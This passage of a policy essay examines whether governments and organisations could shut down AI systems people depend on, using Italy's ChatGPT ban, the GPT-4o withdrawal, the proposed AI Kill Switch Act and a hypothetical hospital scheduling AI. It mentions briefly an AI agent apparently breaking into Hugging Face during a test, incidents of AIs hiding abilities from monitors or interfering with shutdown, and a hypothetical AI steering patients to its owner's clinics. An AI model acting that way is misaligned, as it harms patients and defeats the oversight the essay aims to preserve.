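Claude was also far from being an AI steward. It summarised information for people who made the decisions, and the military had not used it long enough for many skills to decay. The head of the department ordered its removal for reasons unrelated to any harm to its users. An AI that had run a department for twenty years would be much harder to remove, even if a competitor were ready to replace it.

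### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

The withdrawal of ChatGPT from Italy in 2023 provides a rare measurement of how suddenly losing an AI affects people's work. At the end of March, the country's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, objecting to how OpenAI had collected training data and to the lack of an age check. OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT, then restored access about four weeks later after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

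In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe around the time Italy banned ChatGPT. They tracked more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, and then recovered.

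The recovery does not prove that the programmers had learned to work without ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a rise in the use of tools to bypass internet blocks, such as Tor, which hides where a user is connecting from. Some programmers had probably spent those two days finding a way back to ChatGPT. Such evasion makes a shutdown less painful, but it also means that the shutdown hasn't fully worked. The shutdown of a hospital scheduler would be harder to evade, because the scheduler needs access to the hospital's own systems.

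*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, makes the fall of one half look less reliable. It uses daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. After the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been wasting time on ChatGPT's bad suggestions, which were common in early 2023. ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy lost it, so programmers' skills had little time to fade, and a ban today could have very different effects.

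Italy's ban on ChatGPT worked fairly well as a use of formal control. The Garante stopped the service for a month without causing a disaster, and it got some of the changes it wanted. It ordered a similar block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. Regulators who have safely stopped an AI once may find it easier to do so again, as Canadian premiers did with the notwithstanding clause.

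### The model that users wanted back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. The company had the legal right and technical means to do this, and its replacement did better on most tests. But many users were upset. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others missed its warm manner or had come to think of it as a friend. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give paying customers the old model back. He later called it a mistake to withdraw models suddenly when people depended on them in their work.

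OpenAI had judged GPT-5 a good fallback because of what it could do, but these users cared about how it felt to talk to. In a public vote on shutting down a steward, people might likewise refuse to give up one they were fond of, even if a rival could do its job well. A board that counted only cancelled operations would underestimate the resistance to a shutdown.

In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would again withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT, on 13 February, and this time it kept to the plan despite protests and petitions. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure understates the remaining attachment, because by then only paying customers could choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, the share among paying customers would be about 2%. ChatGPT had so many users that even 0.1% was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

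Still, most people had been able to move at their own pace because both models were available for six months. A hospital with enough time could likewise run a new scheduler beside the old one. But if the old one was harming patients, a six-month overlap would prolong that harm for the sake of a smooth changeover.

### A day when ChatGPT failed

Outages are the closest thing to an unannounced drill for withdrawing an AI system. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and other OpenAI services worked badly or not at all for much of the day. OpenAI traced the fault to a routine operating system update that cut many of its servers off from the network. Engineers needed hours to restore them all. Many people complained online, and some presumably switched to a rival or waited.

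There is some evidence that such failures affect what people do as well as how they feel. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that trading in American shares fell during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies that had just released news. Some investors seem to have used ChatGPT to make sense of the news and to have traded less when they couldn't. They could wait until the next day to trade, so the study doesn't show how they would have managed if ChatGPT had never come back.

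An outage is an imperfect guide to the harm a real shutdown would do. It can make the harm look too great because nobody has had time to prepare, or too small because people put off their work until the service returns. A hospital can postpone routine operations for a day with little harm, but after a month some of those patients will be seriously ill.

Rival AI services may also fail together. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large part of the internet, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users for several hours. Anyone who had paid for both as a precaution could have lost access to both. The models had been trained separately, so a buyer who checked only that they were different would have missed that both services relied on Cloudflare.

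### How much firms and workers use AI

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to US Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it every day.

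Three-quarters of businesses apparently still work without AI, and more than a third of employees use it but not daily. Most of these people could probably carry on much as before if they lost AI tomorrow. This suggests American workplaces as a whole are closer to the hospital's first year than to its tenth, although some firms could be much further along than the national averages.

But the Census figures measure use, which doesn't always mean dependence. A translator may use AI every day and still be able to translate without it, only more slowly. The figures count a firm that uses AI to tidy up its emails the same way as a firm that has dismissed the people who used to do its accounts. They also don't show whether a firm has a second supplier, which was the difference between Lockheed Martin's situation and the Pentagon's.

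Surveys of workers can miss the most dependent organisations. Suppose the AI draws up all the rotas at the twelve hospitals. A nurse who reads her shifts off a noticeboard might truthfully tell Gallup that she never uses AI at work, even though she wouldn't know when to come in if the scheduler stopped.

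## Shutdown laws, drills and fallbacks: can the power be kept usable?

In 2026 legislators in several countries proposed giving governments the power to shut down an AI. The most detailed proposal is the U.S. *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would create a formal control over the most powerful AI systems, but it would do very little about what people lose when a system is shut down.

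### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The bill applies to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. It covers such a system only if the company running it offers it to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

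Covered companies would have to be able to stop their AI producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down entirely. They would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. These incidents include an AI hiding its abilities from a monitoring system, an AI pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, interference with a lawful shutdown, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. Incidents during structured testing would not count.

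After a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take any of these steps if the response was proportionate. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had obeyed, and the department would then verify this by inspection or audit. Such a check might have settled the question of when Claude stopped working inside Maven.

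Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. For a company earning $500 million a year from its AI, the larger fine is more than fourteen times its daily revenue. For one earning $50 billion, it is about 15% of daily revenue, so the company might prefer to pay and carry on. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, and a court order would be harder to treat as a business expense.

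In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. That looks unlikely. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that the Associated Press had found that both parties in Congress expected no AI legislation to move. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) describes two rival bills, one that would have a federal institute write standards for controlling AI agents and another called the AI Emergency Button Act.

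### Where the bill deals with dependence

Lieu's bill takes dependence into account. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary must consider a graduated set of measures that starts with slowing the AI down or disabling one of its abilities, and that includes moving an operation that depends on the AI to "a backup system or an earlier version". The Secretary must also consider the risk that such a measure would disrupt critical infrastructure. People lose less than D when an AI is slowed down, and a working backup raises F, so these are the right things to consider.

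But the Secretary could consider backups and then require none. The bill does not require anyone to rehearse a shutdown or to employ people who could do the AI's work, and its shutdown standards would be voluntary. Its duties also fall on the AI company, not the customer. The hospital network does not sell its AI scheduler, so it could let its last human scheduler retire without breaking any rule. An earlier version of the same model would be a cheap backup, but it might share the fault that led to the shutdown.

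The bill is also aimed at rogue AIs. Suppose one company both built and ran the hospital AI, and told it to send profitable patients to the company's private clinics. If the AI obeyed, it would be doing what its developer and operator intended, so the Secretary would have no covered incident to act on. Most of the diversions that a rising D makes possible would be of this kind.

Broadband Breakfast noticed that the bill might not have covered the incident that helped to prompt it, because that incident involved a model OpenAI had not released. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI had disclosed that an AI agent using the model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test.

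### The case against a broad shutdown power

The American government has already shut down an AI without such a law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so the order became a worldwide shutdown, according to *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which summarizes an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. One of the models, Claude Fable 5, had been on general release for three days, so hardly anybody can have depended on it yet. The episode therefore doesn't show that officials would shut down an AI that ran hospitals.

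Rozenshtein complained that no coherent legal standard governed the order. Critics of Lieu's bill think it would make matters worse. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warned that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". That is an exaggeration, since the Secretary would have to identify an incident, consult two other officials and report to Congress, and the company could go to court. But a company that objected within 48 hours would be appealing to the same Secretary who gave the order. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary did not reply within five days, the appeal would fail. The definition of an incident is also loose, since plenty of ordinary chatbots have pursued a goal that their developers did not intend.

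Anyone who accepts Pettit's account of domination should share some of this worry, since an official who controlled the switch could use it for blackmail. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) also objects that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would decide on a shutdown, what would be shut down, and when that would be justified.

Other critics think that using the switch would itself cause harm. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes this claim in its headline. A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, argues more cautiously that if the authorities do not know which services rely on a system and have no tested plan, they may have to choose between leaving a dangerous AI running and disabling services unrelated to the incident.

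This objection gets stronger as D rises, and it would be hard to answer for the hospital network in its tenth year. But abolishing the switch would leave the hospitals just as dependent on the AI. The objection supports building a fallback before anyone needs to use the switch.

The existing power to shut down an AI is also less complete than people may assume. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that if an AI system escaped the control of the company running it, neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut off its electricity.

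Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, thinks the bigger difficulty is getting anyone to use a switch. He told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that stopping a system at a single site is technically trivial, because "you literally unplug a cable". But he said companies have incentives not to do it, because a shutdown would disrupt their operations and put them at a competitive disadvantage. Lieu's bill would partly fix this by letting an official decide, who would not lose the company's revenue. But the official would still have to answer for every cancelled operation and could not prove that the shutdown had prevented something worse.

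### Europe's stop buttons and Britain's refusal

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and applying in stages, puts duties on an AI's users as well as its makers. If a system counts as high-risk, such as one that triages emergency patients, the person overseeing it must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

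This comes closer to usable control than the American bill does, because the hospital would have duties of its own. But an overseer can know when to press the button without knowing how to allocate beds afterwards. The EU's Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but it does not require a hospital to keep staff who can work without the AI. Without such staff, shutting down the scheduler could endanger the hospital's operations even if the scheduler itself halts safely.

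National authorities can also make a company withdraw a dangerous AI system from the market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had similar powers over general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on, and it can fine companies that refuse. These powers apply even if the AI has not gone rogue, so they would cover some cases that Lieu's bill leaves out. The Act does not specify who would do the model's work after a withdrawal.

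The Labour MP Alex Sobel tried to amend a British cyber security bill so that ministers could acquire "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, during an emergency (ControlAI, *Alex Sobel's amendment*). The government rejected the idea in September. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

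A British switch would do little to stop a foreign criminal who uses a foreign model, but an AI that schedules British hospitals can harm their patients only through those hospitals, so stopping it there would be enough. The government has not ruled out every power of this kind. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill as govt weighs extra AI controls* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. In October they proposed a clause that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

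In December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave another reason for caution, telling the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He may be right about how the companies would react, in which case Britain's dependence on foreign suppliers is discouraging it from creating a formal control long before it has anything like a steward. IT Pro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security* argues that British firms should rely less on foreign technology, which would make both a law and a shutdown easier to consider.

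### What could keep the power usable

None of these laws would preserve the hospital network's ability to manage without its AI, but the network could do so itself. The table gives a rough judgement of what each measure would achieve.

| Measure | Shutdown cost | Ability to cope | Normal use of the control | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled drills | Slightly lower, because drills expose faults | Preserved for whatever staff rehearse | Yes, if drills are frequent and real | Disruption |
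| Staffed manual fallback | Lower | Preserved | Only if staff regularly do the work | Wages and lost capacity |
| Several suppliers | Much lower, unless they share a fault | Preserved for switching, not for doing without AI | Yes, if work moves between them | Duplicate contracts, smaller benefits of scale |
| Partial shutdown | Low for each use, unchanged for a full shutdown | Preserved for the parts people stop | Yes | A system that is harder to build |
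| Permission that lapses | Unchanged | Not preserved | Yes, though renewal can become automatic | Accidental stoppages |

### Restarting a dead power grid

Power engineers rehearse restarting the grid after a total blackout, an emergency that most of them will never see. A typical power station needs electricity from the grid to start up, so engineers rely on a few stations that can start alone, often hydroelectric dams. They use these to start others nearby and then connect the restarted parts of the grid, a procedure called a black start.

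North American rules require each of these stations to show at least once every three years that it can start without outside power. The coordinators who oversee regional grids must hold two restoration drills or simulations a year, and control-room staff must train for restoration annually. Engineers test the equipment piece by piece and simulate the rest, without blacking out a real city. This keeps the cost low but leaves some doubt about how the pieces would work together.

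Spain and Portugal had to restart their grids for real on 28 April 2025, when the power failed across the mainland of both countries shortly after 12:30 pm. Engineers brought in electricity from France and Morocco and started hydroelectric stations. They had restored Portugal's transmission grid soon after midnight and Spain's by about 4 am. Their performance was impressive, since probably few of them had handled anything on that scale before.

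In Venezuela in March 2019, by contrast, several attempts to restart the grid failed and much of the country had no power for days. The state electricity company had lost many experienced engineers, but it had also neglected its equipment and relied heavily on a single dam. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference was due to skill and practice.

Drills can also fail to reproduce the conditions in which people will need the fallback. When the Texas grid came close to collapse in the severe freeze of February 2021, most of the state's black-start generators broke down, ran short of fuel or failed to start at some point. A routine test on a mild day would not have revealed that the cold could disable the grid and its backup together. A hospital drill could mislead the board in the same way if staff took over the scheduling but still used the AI's list of waiting patients.

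A black start also restores the same grid that failed, but people who shut down a steward because they no longer trust it will have to live without it, perhaps for years. They can learn little from a weekend rehearsal about how they would manage in the third month.

American hospitals already hold one drill of this kind, running their emergency generators for half an hour every month and for four hours every three years. Managers put up with this because it costs little more than the diesel. A drill that cancelled operations would meet far more resistance, as the hospital board showed when it kept putting off its practice shutdown.

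### Learning to navigate by the stars again

In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy stopped requiring its students to learn celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars with a sextant. Satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate, but officers came to worry that an enemy could jam the signals or attack the system. The Navy resumed teaching celestial navigation to ships' navigators in 2011, and the Naval Academy followed in 2015.

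A sextant fixes a ship's position to within a mile or two, which is much less precise than satellite navigation but good enough for crossing an ocean. Similarly, a fallback can be much worse than the system it replaces and still prevent most of the harm from a shutdown, provided that having no fallback would be far worse. The hospital board might settle for a manual system that handled only emergencies and urgent operations.

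The Navy's decision is encouraging because it came after more than a decade of neglect. But the skill had survived outside the Navy. Textbooks and almanacs were still in print, and the US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for civilian ships, had kept teaching it. If every hospital in a country handed its scheduling to an AI in the same few years, there might be nobody left who could teach staff to do it themselves.

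Teaching officers celestial navigation also doesn't guarantee that they could use it in an emergency. The Naval Academy's students got only a few hours of lessons, enough to understand the method but hardly enough to learn to take a good reading from a rolling deck. The lessons were also easy to add because they didn't interfere with anything. A ship's crew can practise with a sextant while the satellite receiver stays on, but hospital staff can't fully practise manual scheduling while the AI is still assigning the beds.

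### Running one hospital by hand

The network could get round this by always scheduling one of its twelve hospitals by hand, and changing the hospital every month. Scheduling all twelve by hand takes 60 trained people, so one hospital needs five. If 60 staff each did the job for one month a year and other work the rest of the time, the network would keep all 60 in practice for the price of five full-time posts.

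The network would also treat fewer patients under the scheme. The AI lets each hospital treat a third more than before, so putting one hospital back on hand scheduling cuts its capacity by a quarter, or about 2% of the network's total. On the earlier illustrative figures, a well-kept fallback was worth from less than 1% to nearly 5% of what the steward provides, depending on how likely the board was to need it, so the scheme could be worth more or less than the capacity it gives up. It would preserve only part of the early fallback, because if every hospital went back to hand scheduling, the network would have no spare theatres for the extra patients.

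The rotation would also let the board compare the hospital that people were scheduling with the eleven that the AI ran. If the AI had slowly begun to favour its owner's private clinics, referrals to those clinics should fall in whichever hospital had gone manual that month. The fallback would then help people estimate p as well as lower D. Some patients would wait longer because of the exercise, and the board would owe them an honest explanation.

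A real hospital shutdown shows what happens without such practice. On 14 May 2021, Ireland's health service turned off its computer systems nationwide because criminals had broken into them. Staff went back to pen and paper, hospitals cancelled many appointments, and full recovery took about four months. The accounting firm PwC, which reviewed the attack for the health service, found that the service had no documented plan for recovering its systems from an attack on that scale.

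Officials still gave the order within hours. They could see that criminals were in the network and that waiting would let the damage spread, so p was close to 1 and L was very large. Officials would not have that certainty if a steward's conduct declined slowly.

### Smaller switches and second suppliers

Shutting down only part of an AI system limits the disruption, so operators can use the control often. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, a session, one AI agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). It blocks the passwords and other credentials the agent needs. A hospital with something similar could stop its AI from ordering drugs but leave it in charge of the rotas.

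Frequent small stoppages can also change how engineers build systems. Netflix uses a program that switches off some of the company's servers at random during working hours. Its engineers know that any server may go down, so they design services that keep running without it. Shutdowns stay routine there, and viewers rarely notice them.

This works because another server can take over at once. Hospital tasks depend more on one another. If the AI draws up the rotas to fit its own theatre schedule, stopping only the scheduling will disrupt the rotas too. The designers therefore have to keep the tasks separate from the start and give up some of the efficiency of planning everything together. A record of successful small shutdowns could also make the board overconfident, since it might have paused the drug ordering a hundred times and still be unable to stop the whole system.

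A second supplier does more to lower D, and the Pentagon's move to several models suggests that a large organisation can make such a switch within a year. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already requires banks and insurers to have and test plans for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. Like a bank's living will, an exit plan is easiest to write while nothing is wrong. Legislators who wanted to protect hospitals could copy this rule almost word for word.

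The network could stay practised at switching suppliers by moving one hospital to a different supplier each year. It would lose some of the benefit of having one AI plan across all twelve hospitals, and it would have to require suppliers to use compatible records. Staff would still lose the ability to do the scheduling themselves, so the network would also need a manual fallback in case every supplier's AI has the same fault.

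### Permission that lapses

Another approach is to make the steward stop unless people renew its permission to run. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each chip in a data centre could be designed to stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a slower version from 2024, in which a regulator would periodically renew a digital licence on each chip.

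A signal every minute mainly helps against an AI that is hard to reach or that blocks orders to stop. It does less about disuse, because presumably a computer would send the signal and nobody would think about it for years. It would also let anyone who could block the signal stop the hospitals. The 2024 proposal warned that criminals might try to exploit such a switch, according to a summary on Slashdot.

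A yearly vote on renewing the steward's mandate would deal with disuse more directly. People would decide about the steward regularly, and those who wanted to stop it would only have to block a renewal instead of organising a majority for an unprecedented act. The British Parliament still has to renew the law on military discipline, as it did when kings depended on its renewal for their armies. Few voters have heard of this formality today, but no one doubts that Parliament has the right to refuse. An annual vote can evidently preserve a right for three centuries, even when nobody expects a refusal.

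Legislators sometimes let a power lapse. In March 2020 the US Congress allowed several surveillance powers to expire, including one that let investigators collect business records. The security agencies had other ways to get much of the same information, so D was low. When D is high, a deadline can do harm. After Congress failed to agree on spending in October 2025, large parts of the federal government closed for 43 days, although hardly anyone thought they should close for good. Each party hoped the other would give way first. A minority that could block a steward's renewal could bargain in the same way, using the patients as leverage.

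Permission can also lapse by accident. If ten key-holders must all renew it every month and each is 99% reliable, at least one will fail to in about one month in ten. Requiring only six of the ten to renew would almost remove the problem, and so would a notice period in which the AI gradually wound down its work. But renewal does not lower D or train anyone. If a lapse would mean cancelling operations for months, the board will renew every year whatever it thinks of the steward.

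### Who pays for an idle fallback

All these measures cost money, which a competitor can save by skipping them. Many hospitals have margins of only a few per cent, so treating 2% fewer patients because of a practice scheme would noticeably affect their finances. If an insurer or a health ministry compared hospitals on price and waiting times, the careful hospital would look badly run. Managers would also have a reason to cut the scheme, since they would get credit for the saving and their successors would have to deal with the consequences.

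Supporters of Lieu's bill reply that safety helps companies to compete. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), a statement from Ted Lieu's office. He expects companies that can monitor and stop their AI agents to win customers that others can't. This may well be true of an off switch, which costs a developer little and reassures buyers. The argument is less convincing for a staffed fallback, whose benefits go largely to people outside the firm. Drivers also use their brakes on every journey and soon notice when they wear out, whereas an AI shutdown that nobody rehearses could stop working without anyone noticing.

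A rule that binds every competitor removes much of the disadvantage. Swedes have nearly stopped using cash, and any bank that kept handling it while its rivals stopped would have had higher costs. Since 2021 Swedish law has required the largest banks to keep providing cash services, so they share the cost. Electricity customers also share the cost of black starts, which restart a grid after a blackout. The operator of the largest American grid, which serves about 65 million people, has been paying power stations roughly $70 million a year, or about a dollar a person, to stand ready for one.

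Trained people cost more to keep than standby generators, and no national rule can bind foreign competitors. That matters a great deal for a software company or a bank, but much less for hospitals, power grids and welfare offices, which mostly serve people nearby and can't lose them to a cheaper country. These services are also the hardest to do without, so governments have the most freedom to require fallbacks where D is likely to be highest.

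Some of this spending would still be wasteful. If an AI had many good rivals that shared none of its faults, a large manual staff would add little, and the money might save more lives if spent on nurses. A fallback can also continue after it is no longer needed, only because the people it employs defend it. The board could reduce the waste by keeping enough trained staff for emergencies and urgent work, relying on a second supplier for the rest, and testing both on real wards.

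Keeping the power usable also costs less if people start early. In the network's first year, the schedulers still work there and the old software still runs, so requiring the network to keep five people scheduling by hand would cost little more than their wages. In the tenth year, the network would have to pay for about two years of retraining before it could safely practise a full shutdown.
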